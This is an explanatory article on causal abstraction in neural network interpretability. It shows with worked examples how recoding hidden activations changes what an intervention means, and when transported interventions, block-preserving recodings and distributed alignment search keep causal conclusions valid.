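# Recoding neural network representations while preserving the effects of interventions

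## Neural networks as causal models, and what recoding means

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, called its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms how a trained network arrives at its outputs. They often change an activation in the middle of a computation and see whether the output changes. If it does, they conclude that the network uses whatever the activation stands for.

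A researcher doesn't have to describe a layer unit by unit. Rotating the axes, or replacing two units by their sum and difference, still gives a complete description of the same state. Recoding means changing from one such description to another. Some recodings preserve every causal conclusion, as long as the experimenter translates the interventions as well as the activations. Without that translation, two people can study the same network in the same state, run what looks to both of them like the same experiment, and disagree about what causes the output. The smallest example needs only two hidden units and one addition.

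### The forward pass as a causal model

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of some other variables, called its parents. If the dependencies contain no loops, one can compute every variable's value by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward.

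A neural network fits this definition. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations, H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1) and Y = f3(H2), where X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The activations are the variables and the layer functions are the mechanisms. Computing the equations in order is the network's forward pass. The network has no internal randomness, so a given input always produces the same activations and output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this reading as standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, and takes the computation graph as the causal graph.

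Causal inference is usually hard because some causes are hidden and most experiments are impossible, but neural networks have neither problem. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and change every small variable in a network with perfect precision. Researchers still lack a description of the network that a person can follow. A list of every multiplication in the forward pass is a true causal account, but it helps answer almost none of the questions people have about the system.

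### Changing one thing at a time

A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value regardless of its causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit that has four binary inputs, A1 to A4. Variable B1 is 1 when A1 and A2 match, B2 is 1 when A3 and A4 match, and the output C is 1 when B1 and B2 match. When all four inputs are 0, B1, B2 and C all equal 1. Setting B2 to 0 leaves the inputs unchanged, because they are upstream. C's mechanism still compares B1 with B2, which are now 1 and 0, so C becomes 0.

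Ablation, the most familiar intervention on networks, replaces an activation with a neutral value, usually zero or the activation's average over a dataset. It resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers damage a brain region and take a resulting deficit as a sign that the region helps to produce the behaviour. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an ablation can indicate whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

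An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is more informative. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its state. Then the experimenter runs it on a second input, the base, and overwrites the same part with the recorded values. The inserted numbers are therefore ones that the network really produces on some input, which nobody can take for granted with a zero. (Some authors use "activation patching" more loosely, for ablations as well.)

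### High-level models and how to test them

Interchange interventions are useful because a researcher can predict their results from a hypothesis. Suppose a network always adds three numbers correctly. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, keeps the third aside, and then adds the third to the sum. This hypothesis is a high-level model, a small causal model whose variables are human concepts, proposed to describe what the network computes.

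A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method illustrates the test with numbers. On the input (1, 3, 5), the high-level model has an intermediate sum of 4 and an output of 9. On (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second gives an output of 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the part of the network thought to hold the intermediate sum and checks whether the output is 14.

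The suspected place might instead hold the sum of the last two numbers. The network still adds perfectly, but the swap carries over 5 + 6 = 11, the network adds the untouched 1, and the output is 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. For pairs of inputs made of random digits from 0 to 9, this network would match only when the first number minus the third is the same in both inputs. That happens for 6.7% of pairs, so the network scores 6.7% as an implementation of the proposed algorithm, purely because it adds in a different order.

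Interchange-intervention accuracy depends on the choice of interventions. In Asiaee's example, an experimenter swaps each high-level coordinate with some probability. A probability of 0.1 tests the model under mild changes, and 0.5 tests it under much more severe ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless its author says how the swaps were drawn.

In an early application to language, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*) trained two networks to judge how pairs of logically complex sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. One network reached 88% accuracy and the other 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the more accurate network partly realised the causal structure of a tree-shaped logical algorithm, and that the other did not.

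To line up a high-level variable with a network, a researcher also needs an encoding, which is a rule for matching activation values to values of the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network by hand that carries out the matching circuit and encodes B1 in two units. One unit outputs A1 − A2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with A2 − A1. Both units are at 0 when the inputs match, and one is at 1 and the other at 0 when they differ, so equal activations stand for "match" and unequal ones for "no match". The pair is a representation of B1, meaning that its activations are taken to carry information about B1. Neither unit would be enough alone, since each is at 0 both when the inputs match and in one of the two cases where they differ.

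### What a recoding can preserve

A recoding maps one set of variables describing a network's state to another set describing the same state. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work with recodings that are bijections, meaning that each old state corresponds to exactly one new state and vice versa, so no information is lost.

A practical reason to recode is that training tends to spread a concept over many units and to let several concepts share the same units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that was trained, rather than built by hand, on a version of the matching task. Experimenters could not find the matching algorithm in the network when they treated sets of hidden units as the variables, but they found it after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. The high-level model of such a network is therefore a claim about recoded variables.

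A recoding preserves behaviour if the outputs stay the same on every input, and it preserves interventions if the outcomes also stay the same under every corresponding intervention.

Any invertible recoding can preserve behaviour, because the next layer can undo the recoding before using the values. But preserving behaviour doesn't guarantee preserving the effects of interventions. The two adding networks above agree on every input, yet give different results when someone intervenes on their internal values. The second property is harder to preserve because it depends on which interventions count as "corresponding". Asiaee distinguishes a map that translates states into states from one that translates interventions into interventions, and the second map is itself part of the claim being tested. A researcher who supplies only the first has specified what the new numbers are, but not what it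 means to change one of them.

### One state, two verdicts

Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and an output y = h1 + h2. On one input the hidden state is (3, 2), so y = 5. An experimenter sets h2 to 0 and leaves h1 unchanged. The output falls to 3, and the experimenter concludes that h2 affects the output.

A second experimenter describes the same hidden state by u = h1 + h2 and v = h2. This recoding loses no information, since h1 = u − v and h2 = v. In the new variables the state is (5, 2) and the output is y = u. When the second experimenter sets v to 0 and keeps u at 5, the output is still 5, so v seems to have no effect on it.

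Yet v equals h2 on every input, so a probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from activations, could recover h2 from v without error. That cannot settle the dispute, because a probe measures only correlation. Geiger and colleagues warned in 2021 that a probe can succeed on a representation with no causal role.

The choice of zero doesn't cause the conflict either. Suppose a second input produces the hidden state (1, 4), and both experimenters use it as the source of an interchange intervention. Copying h2 = 4 into the first run gives y = 3 + 4 = 7, while copying v = 4, with u left at 5, gives y = 5.

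Each causal graph is correct for its own list of variables. *Causal Abstraction* counts variable A as a parent of variable B if changing A alone, with all the other variables held at some setting, can change the output of B's mechanism. By that test, the mechanism y = h1 + h2 has an arrow from h2 to y, and the mechanism y = u has no arrow from v to y.

The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Geiger, Harding and Icard redescribe their matching circuit with D1 and D2 in place of B1 and B2. D1 is computed as B1 was, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. D1 has the same value as B1 on every input, but flipping B1 flips the output, while flipping D1 leaves it unchanged. Zaghw and colleagues apply a recoding of the same form as u and v to two binary variables, keeping one and replacing the other with a combination of both.

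A variable can have an effect in one coding and none in another because the two experiments leave the network in different states. The experiments look alike if we consider only that variable, but we can see the difference by writing out the whole state after each one.

| | h1 | h2 | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| First experimenter sets h2 to 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
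| Second experimenter sets v to 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, h1 has risen from 3 to 5. The second experimenter never mentioned h1, but setting h2 to 0 while holding u = h1 + h2 at 5 forces h1 up to 5. A hard intervention leaves every other mechanism alone, and which mechanisms count as the others depends on the list of variables. Both experimenters reported their results correctly, but the first held h1 fixed and the second held the sum fixed. To repeat the first experiment in the new variables, the second experimenter would have needed the transported intervention, which lowers u along with v.

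## The condition for a recoding to preserve interventions

The intervention that lowers u along with v is an example of a transported intervention. To construct any such intervention, the experimenter converts the new variables back to the old ones, intervenes on those, and recodes the result. If the experimenter translates the mechanisms in the same way, the two descriptions agree on the outcome of every intervention. This works for every invertible recoding.

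### Translating mechanisms and interventions

We can treat all of a model's mechanisms as a single function, F, which takes a list of values, one for each variable, and returns the values that the mechanisms compute from it. In the example, the mechanisms set h1 to 3, h2 to 2 and y to h1 + h2, so F(h1, h2, y) = (3, 2, h1 + h2). A list is a solution of the model if F leaves it unchanged, because every variable then already has the value its mechanism gives it. The only solution here is (3, 2, 5). In a network without loops, the solution is the result of the forward pass.

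A hard intervention is also a function on such lists. "Set h2 to 0" is the function I(h1, h2, y) = (h1, 0, y), which overwrites one entry and keeps the others. Under this intervention, the model computes the mechanisms' values and then applies I to them. The combined function is I∘F, where the function on the right acts first. It returns (3, 0, h1 + h2), and its only solution is (3, 0, 3).

Now let T be the recoding. It sends (h1, h2, y) to (h1 + h2, h2, y), and its inverse T⁻¹ sends (u, v, y) back to (u − v, v, y). Zaghw and colleagues write the translation in two short formulas:

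- the mechanisms F become T∘F∘T⁻¹
- the intervention I becomes T∘I∘T⁻¹

Both formulas decode the new variables into the old ones, apply F or I to those, and recode the result. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call the model with the translated mechanisms the bijective translation of the original.

To recode the mechanisms, we first decode (u, v, y) to (u − v, v, y). F maps this to (3, 2, u), because (u − v) + v = u, and T recodes the result as (5, 2, u). So the recoded model sets u to 5, v to 2 and y to u. This is the model the second experimenter used, and it was correct.

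To recode the intervention I, we again start by decoding, which gives (u − v, v, y). The intervention changes this to (u − v, 0, y), and recoding leaves that unchanged because (u − v) + 0 = u − v. "Set h2 to 0" therefore becomes (u, v) → (u − v, 0). This maps (5, 2) to (3, 0), and since y copies u, the output is 3, as in the first experiment.

The recipe also translates operations on the new variables into the old ones. Setting v to 0 leaves u unchanged, so in the old variables it becomes (h1, h2) → (h1 + h2, 0), which is why h1 rose to 5 in the second experiment. The table gives four operations in both descriptions, with the output each produces from the starting state h = (3, 2).

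| Operation | New (h1, h2) | New (u, v) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h1 to 0 | (0, h2) | (v, v) | 2 |
| Set h2 to 0 | (h1, 0) | (u − v, 0) | 3 |
| Set u to 0 | (−h2, h2) | (0, v) | 0 |
| Set v to 0 | (h1 + h2, 0) | (u, 0) | 5 |

Setting a variable to a constant in one description can correspond to an edit that depends on the current state in the other. For instance, setting h1 to 0 copies v into u. Setting u to a fixed number would not have the same effect on every input, whatever the number.

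### Why the outcomes always agree

The general claim is that intervening with I and then recoding the outcome gives the same result as intervening on the recoded model with T∘I∘T⁻¹. The proof takes four steps.

1. Under the transported intervention, the recoded model's combined function is (T∘I∘T⁻¹)∘(T∘F∘T⁻¹).
2. In the middle, T⁻¹ immediately undoes T. What remains is T∘(I∘F)∘T⁻¹.
3. Let s be a solution of the original model under I, so that I(F(s)) = s. Give T(s) to the function from step 2. T⁻¹ decodes it to s, I∘F returns s, and T recodes that as T(s). So T(s) is a solution of the recoded model.
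4. Let t be any solution of the recoded model, so that T(I(F(T⁻¹(t)))) = t. Applying T⁻¹ to both sides gives I(F(T⁻¹(t))) = T⁻¹(t). So t is the recoding of a solution of the original model, and the recoded model has no extra solutions.

Geiger and colleagues prove the same theorem by starting instead with a hard intervention on the new variables and constructing the matching operation on the old ones. The last two rows of the table come from this construction.

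The proof only requires T to have an inverse, which the cancellation in step 2 depends on. T doesn't have to be linear or continuous, and its outputs don't have to mean anything to a person. Recodings that lose information have no inverse, so they need further conditions. The proof also holds for models with loops, which may have several solutions or none.

In the terms of *Causal Abstraction*, T and the rule that turns I into T∘I∘T⁻¹ together form an exact transformation. An exact transformation is a pair of maps, τ for states and ω for interventions, such that applying τ to the outcome of any intervention I gives the outcome of ω(I) in the other model. The map ω must also preserve inclusion, so if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations. Exact transformations can be chained, so a researcher who recodes a layer twice can combine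 the two translations into one.

The idea goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), whose definition required only that some suitable ω exist. Geiger and colleagues require the researcher to specify ω, although they consider the difference inessential. That difference matters a good deal for the two experimenters, because a suitable ω exists for their recoding but isn't the one they had in mind when they both wrote "set the second variable to 0".

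### The two laws of an intervention algebra

The transported version of "set h2 to 0" changes two variables at once, and the change depends on the state. It's fair to ask whether such an operation still deserves the name "intervention". Geiger and colleagues answer by looking at how hard interventions combine, and find two laws:

- Interventions on different variables commute. Setting h1 and then h2 has the same effect as setting h2 and then h1.
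- A later intervention on the same variable overrides an earlier one. Setting h2 to 7 and then to 0 has the same effect as setting it to 0.

A set of operations is an intervention algebra if the operations combine exactly as hard interventions on some list of variables do. The two laws are enough to determine this structure. They let us simplify any sequence of interventions by deleting each one that a later intervention on the same variable overrides, then sorting the rest into a fixed order. Two sequences have the same effect exactly when they simplify to the same result.

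The variables can differ from the ones the model started with. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example where the variables are whole numbers and each operation fixes one decimal digit. Fixing the tens digit of 1234 at 7 gives 1274, and then fixing the units digit at 9 gives 1279. The reverse order gives the same number, and fixing the tens digit again overrides the earlier choice. So these operations behave like hard interventions on a model with one variable for each digit.

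Not every change to a model satisfies the second law, under which repeating a change has no further effect. Flipping the output of a binary variable's mechanism breaks the law, because flipping it twice restores the original mechanism. Adding 1 to an activation also breaks it, because doing so twice adds 2.

Translated interventions obey both laws because translation preserves composition. If I and J are two interventions, then (T∘I∘T⁻¹)∘(T∘J∘T⁻¹) = T∘(I∘J)∘T⁻¹, because the T⁻¹ and T in the middle cancel. Any equation between sequences of interventions in the old variables therefore also holds between their translations. In particular, if I and J commute, so do their translations, and if I overrides J, the translation of I overrides the translation of J.

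The running example confirms this. "Set h1 to a" becomes (u, v) → (a + v, v), and "set h2 to b" becomes (u, v) → (u − v + b, b). Applying both in either order gives (a + b, b). Setting h2 to b and then to c gives (u − v + c, c), which does not depend on b.

The laws hold within one list of variables, but they can fail when someone mixes two lists. For example, starting at h = (3, 2), the first experimenter's "set h1 to 0" and the second's "set v to 0" give different results depending on their order. Setting h1 first gives (0, 2), and setting v then moves the remaining activation into h1, giving (2, 0) and an output of 2. Setting v first gives (5, 0), and setting h1 then gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. Because the order matters, these can't be interventions on two different variables in any one list. They can't be interventions on the same variable either, because setting v after h1 gives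 an output of 2, while setting v alone gives 5. So although each operation is a valid intervention, no single list of variables lets us describe both as setting one variable and leaving the rest unchanged.

### A rotated layer

Rotations are the recodings that interpretability researchers use most, and Geiger and colleagues give a small case. A network has two binary inputs, X1 and X2, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. Its hidden layer stores the inputs at an angle of 20 degrees:

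- Y1 = 0.94·X1 + 0.34·X2
- Y2 = 0.94·X2 − 0.34·X1

The output mechanism undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered numbers and checks whether the sum is 2. Recoding the layer by the opposite rotation gives new hidden variables equal to X1 and X2.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the base input (0, 1) and wants to replace the value of X1 with its value from the source input (1, 0). The network outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so a swap that changes only X1 should change the output from 0 to 1.

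The two units have activations of 0.34 and 0.94 on the base input, and 0.94 and −0.34 on the source input. Copying only Y1 from the source gives (0.94, 0.94), from which the output mechanism recovers a sum of about 1.77. The output stays at 0 because the sum isn't 2. An experimenter who stopped here might conclude that the hidden layer holds no separate copy of X1.

The transported intervention rotates the layer back, swaps the first coordinate there, and rotates the layer forward. This moves the units to (1.28, 0.60), and the output becomes 1. Changing one recoded variable required changing both units. *Causal Abstraction* calls this procedure a distributed interchange intervention and defines it for any invertible recoding that leaves the inputs unchanged.

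### Two circuits with the same values

In the examples so far, an experimenter could carry out the transported intervention by overwriting some numbers during a run. The two circuits of Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the experimenter may also have to rewrite a mechanism, even the mechanism of a variable they never mentioned.

Written with XNOR, the function that is 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ, the matching circuit is:

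- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Its redescription is:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

The recoding from the B circuit to the D circuit is D1 = B1 and D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). It has an inverse because applying XNOR twice with the same second bit returns the original bit, so B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2).

To translate "set B1 to b", decode D1 and D2 into B1 and B2, overwrite B1 with b while leaving B2 alone, and recode. The result is D1 = b and D2 = XNOR(b, B2). Since B2's own mechanism is XNOR(A3, A4), the two possible values of b give these replacements:

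| Intervention on the B circuit | New mechanism for D1 | New mechanism for D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | always 1 | 1 when A3 and A4 match, otherwise 0 |
| Set B1 to 0 | always 0 | 1 when A3 and A4 differ, otherwise 0 |

In both rows, D2 stops depending on A1 and A2. It must, because fixing B1 in the B circuit cuts off the only route from A1 and A2 to the output. The D circuit has a second route, directly into D2, which the transported intervention has to close.

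D1 always equals B1, and flipping B1 always changes the output. But flipping D1 never does, because D2 is computed directly from the four inputs and doesn't use D1.

The difference arises because setting D1 to 0 while D2 stays fixed also changes B2. When all the inputs are 0, B1 and B2 are both 1. Setting D1 to 0 while D2 stays at 1 decodes to B1 = 0 and B2 = XNOR(0, 1) = 0. The two B variables still match, and C stays at 1. D2 has the same role here as the sum u in the addition example.

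The replacements in the table are right only if nobody has already intervened on B2, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out in a footnote. Suppose an experimenter has set B2 to 0 and now wants to set B1 to 1. Replacing D2's mechanism with "1 when A3 and A4 match" would make D2 depend on A3 and A4 again, which would undo the earlier intervention. The correct operation edits the mechanisms currently in place. To set B1 to b, it changes D2 to XNOR(b, XNOR(old D1, old D2)). With B2 already at 0, setting B1 to 1 gives the constants D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, and intervening in the opposite order gives the same constants.

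In general, therefore, a transported intervention is a rule for turning old mechanisms into new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a rule an interventional. With these rules, every experiment on the B circuit has an exact counterpart on the D circuit, but this leaves open whether the D circuit carries out the matching algorithm.

### Deciding which interventions are the same

Zaghw and colleagues state that any bijection preserves exactness if the model and its interventions are transformed with it. Every invertible recoding passes the test under that condition, so a researcher who reports only that one passes has told us nothing about that recoding. Whether it passes in other cases depends on how the interventions are paired. If the two experimenters pair "set h2 to 0" with "set v to 0" because h2 and v always have the same value, the outputs are 3 and 5 and the test fails. If they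 instead pair "set h2 to 0" with (u, v) → (u − v, 0), the test passes.

The problem was studied before it came up in interpretability. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes two particles first by their positions, P1 and P2, and then by the mixtures C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes both mixtures, giving C = 3 and D = 6. If the second particle had been at 5, the same move would have given C = 5 and D = 10.

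The algebra gives no reason to prefer one description over the other, because changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. For example, if C = 1 and D = 3, the particles are at −1/3 and 5/3. Setting C to 0 while keeping D at 3 moves them to −1 and 2.

Spirtes considers a good argument that the positions are nevertheless the real variables, but doubts that it covers most of the cases people care about. The argument is that the particles are in different places, so setting C reliably while holding D fixed would require adjusting both particles at the same moment, each according to where the other is, and no signal travels fast enough for that. But national income and inflation don't occupy separate regions of space. And a drug might well change a patient's total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds of cholesterol, in which case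 the total and the difference would be the natural variables for describing the drug's effect.

I think the argument is weaker still for an artificial network.

 

A researcher can pause the computation, read all the hidden units and overwrite as many as necessary before letting it continue. Holding a sum of units fixed is therefore no harder than holding a single unit fixed, even though each unit has its own place in memory.

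In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. Eberhardt takes the result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can narrow the choice.

If the pairing is a choice, a researcher could also make it after seeing the results. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the danger with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A ends up fixed at 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A too, and asks for another attempt. Sofia does not accept that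 Omar has intervened on B alone until A keeps its old distribution, and then counts that result as confirmation of the prediction.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data also passes every interventional test, so no experiment could refute it. They also prove that several attractive requirements on such a rule can't all hold unless the rule is circular in this way. They then examine five rules that avoid this circularity.

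They study probabilistic models of the outside world, where it may be unclear what an action actually did. In a neural network, the experimenter knows every number that changed but still has to choose what to call the change. The second experimenter can answer any demonstration that h2 matters by pointing out that it also changed u, which will always be true because y copies u. The claim "v has no effect" can turn out false only if the experimenter says in advance which edits to the network count as interventions on v.

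In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) propose starting with a declared set of elementary actions and determining the causal direction from them. In their account, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation.

Their example is an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove a red ball. Swapping changes the blue count but keeps the total fixed, so the same rule still gives the red count from the blue count. Adding or removing a red ball changes the rule but not the blue count. By the definition, the blue count therefore causes the red count. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction would reverse, even though the urn and its contents would be the same.

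The two hidden units are much like the balls. Setting v while holding u fixed moves activation from one unit to the other without changing the total, like a swap. Setting h2 while holding h1 fixed changes the total, like adding or removing a ball. Whether the second unit's activation affects the output depends on which of these edits a researcher means by changing it.

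## Recodings that keep each concept in its own block of coordinates

Transporting an intervention can turn a simple edit into one that depends on the current state, which is awkward for someone who wants to control a network through its concepts. A researcher who has found four coordinates that carry a sentence's sentiment would like to change only those four. A colleague who describes the same layer differently would like to do the same with four other coordinates, but only some recodings allow this.

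### Blocks and constructive abstraction

A block is a group of coordinates that together carry one high-level variable. Zaghw and colleagues formalize this demand with Beckers and Halpern's 2019 definition. The researcher divides the low-level variables, here the coordinates, into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable, and may put coordinates that carry no concept in a leftover group. The researcher then gives each block a function that maps the block's values to a value of its high-level variable.

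These choices determine both maps of an exact transformation. The state map applies each function to its own block. The intervention map pairs each intervention that sets a whole block with one that sets the corresponding high-level variable to the function's output on the block's new values. If the two models then agree on every outcome, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one.

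In the hand-built matching network, the two units that encode B1 form a block, whose function returns 1 if their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. Setting the pair to (0, 0) therefore sets B1 to 1, while setting it to (1, 0) or (0, 1) sets B1 to 0. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the same fibre, which is the set of all low-level values that correspond to one high-level value.

### A recoding that breaks the blocks

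The smallest failure needs two bits, x1 and x2, each its own block. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Zaghw and colleagues consider the recoding (y1, y2) = T(x1, x2) = (x1⊕x2, x2). As with XNOR, applying XOR twice with the same bit restores the original value, so x1 = y1⊕y2 and x2 = y2.

The table transports "set x1 to 0" for each of the four possible states. States with the same y2 share a row, because they decode to the same x2 and the intervention overwrites x1.

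| Starting (y1, y2) | Decoded, with x1 set to 0 | Recoded (y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (1, 0) | x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) or (1, 1) | x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | (1, 1) |

In every row, y1 ends up equal to y2. The transported operation is "copy y2 into y1", and no constant could replace it.

The recoding also leaves the concepts without separate blocks, because recovering the first concept requires both y1 and y2, and recovering the second requires y2. The transformation is still exact, as it is for any invertible recoding, but it is no longer constructive.

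### The largest safe class

Mixing coordinates is harmless if they belong to the same concept. Take the earlier recoding u = h1 + h2 and v = h2, but suppose h1 and h2 now form a single block. Setting the block (h1, h2) to (4, 1) then means setting (u, v) to (5, 1), whatever the state was before. The recoding caused trouble in the earlier example because h1 and h2 were separate targets for intervention.

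Zaghw and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Their safe recodings first apply any invertible change within each block, then permute the coordinates. The permutation must be compatible, meaning it moves each coordinate to a position with the same range of possible values. It may scatter a block's coordinates among those of other blocks, as long as the researcher tracks where they went. Safe recodings preserve every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks, and any other invertible recoding breaks at least one.

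These recodings are safe because they turn a hard intervention on one block into another hard intervention on one block. To transport "set this block to these values", we decode, overwrite and recode. Decoding brings nothing into the block from outside, overwriting discards what was there, and recoding turns the fixed values into other fixed values.

To show that no larger class is safe, the proof uses the abstraction that discards nothing, in which each high-level variable is the complete value of one block. A recoding that preserves every abstraction must preserve this one, so each old block must be computable from a single new block. If two different values of a new block gave the same old value, combining each with the same values for all the other blocks would produce two different new states that decode to the same old state. This is impossible because the recoding is invertible. Decoding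 therefore applies a separate invertible map to each block, so the recoding belongs to the safe class.

A recoding outside the class may still preserve the one abstraction a researcher cares about. The paper's example has four bits in two blocks, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, and the two concepts are x1⊕x2 and x3⊕x4. The recoding (y1, y2, y3, y4) = (x1⊕x3, x2⊕x3, x3, x4) mixes x3 into both coordinates of the first block. Because x3 cancels in y1⊕y2, the first concept is still y1⊕y2, and the second is still y3⊕y4.

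The abstraction survives here, but in a looser sense than in the safe class, because the values written into the block still depend on the state. Transporting "set the first block to (1, 0)" gives an intervention that sets the block to (1, 0) when y3 is 0 and to (0, 1) when y3 is 1. Both pairs lie in the same fibre, so the concept becomes 1 either way.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both models are deterministic.
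- The researcher already has the blocks, their match to the concepts, and an exact constructive abstraction. The theorem offers no way of finding them.
- Interventions are hard and set complete blocks.
- The researcher updates the match between blocks and concepts after the recoding.

The third assumption matters for current practice because sparse autoencoders can split one concept over several features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a concept is split, a researcher who changes just one of those features has edited only part of a block, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the edit means the same thing in another autoencoder's features.

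### Moving an edit between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with ordinary autoencoders, networks that compress an observation into a short code and then reconstruct it. They generate each ten-number observation from four random factors in two pairs, (s1, u1) and (s2, u2). The concepts are s1 and s2, while u1 and u2 are nuisance factors that an edit should leave unchanged. A fixed non-linear formula turns each pair into ten numbers, and the observation is the sum of the two results. Each autoencoder has a four-number code in two blocks of two, and its decoder processes the blocks separately before adding the results.

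The researchers trained one reference model and ten possible recipients. Before testing any interventions, they excluded every model whose reconstruction error was more than 1% of the variance in the data. The reference model and four recipients passed, while the other six recipients had errors of about 10%.

They used labelled examples to fit a linear function from each reference block to its concept. They then encoded the same unlabelled observations with the reference and each recipient, and fitted a map between the corresponding blocks. To set s1 to a new value, they chose the block value closest to the current one among the many that the linear function maps to that new value. They wrote it into the reference code, translated the edited code for each recipient, decoded the results, and compared them with the observation that the true formula gives when only s1 changes.

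Across 5,000 interventions per concept, the error was 0.74% of the variance in the reference model and between 0.93% and 1.19% in the recipients. The recipients' ordinary reconstruction error was already about 0.78%, so the transferred edit added at most about 0.4 percentage points.

This setting is favourable because the decoder has the same additive structure as the formula that generated the data, and the experimenters had labels for the concepts. Since s1 and s2 are independent, the high-level model has no arrow between its two concepts, so the experiment cannot show whether an edit to one concept has the right effect on another.

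### Searching for blocks with a rotation

In a network trained on a real task, nobody supplies the blocks. Early work looked for them among groups of units, which meant trying one group after another and assuming that no two concepts share a unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the layer instead. In the earlier example of a layer rotated by 20 degrees, we knew the angle in advance. Here the search has to find it:

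1. Choose a layer, a high-level model, and the number of rotated coordinates to give each high-level variable.
2. Carry out a distributed interchange intervention, as in that example: rotate the hidden vectors for a base and a source input with the same matrix, R, copy one block from the source to the base, and rotate the result back with R⁻¹.
3. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R to reduce the mismatch.

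The search repeats steps 2 and 3 over many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights. The new hidden vector is R⁻¹(P0·R·h_base + P1·R·h_source), where P1 keeps the coordinates in the block and P0 keeps all the others. In the rotated coordinates, this operation sets one block to fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. The search therefore looks for a recoding that meets the stronger requirement.

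*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that if the search succeeds without rotation, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network's own units. With a rotation, it is a constructive abstraction of the recoded layer. In both cases, the search can only identify a block as a whole, because rotating the axes within a block doesn't change the effect of swapping the whole block. The individual axes therefore have no meaning of their own.

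Geiger and colleagues tested the method on hierarchical equality, the earlier matching task with four objects, w, x, y and z, in place of bits. The correct answer is "true" if (w = x) = (y = z). They trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then tried three high-level models. The table gives the best interchange-intervention accuracies in the first layer; chance is about 0.5.

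| Variables in the high-level model | Learned rotation | Best group of units found by trial | Units closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object w is | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The rotated scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the search's training data. But the same search had almost no success with the identity of w, so it doesn't succeed with just any variable. In the third layer, the search scored about 0.5 for all three models, presumably because the network had already combined the two equalities into an answer.

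A block can score perfectly as a variable without storing that variable directly. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They found a block that scored 1.00 as a variable for whether the first word entails the second. Using a second rotation within that block, they found a part that scored 0.97 to 0.98 as a variable for the identity of a word. So the block stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same test on the block for w = x gave about 0.5, which suggests that the equality network does store the relation itself.

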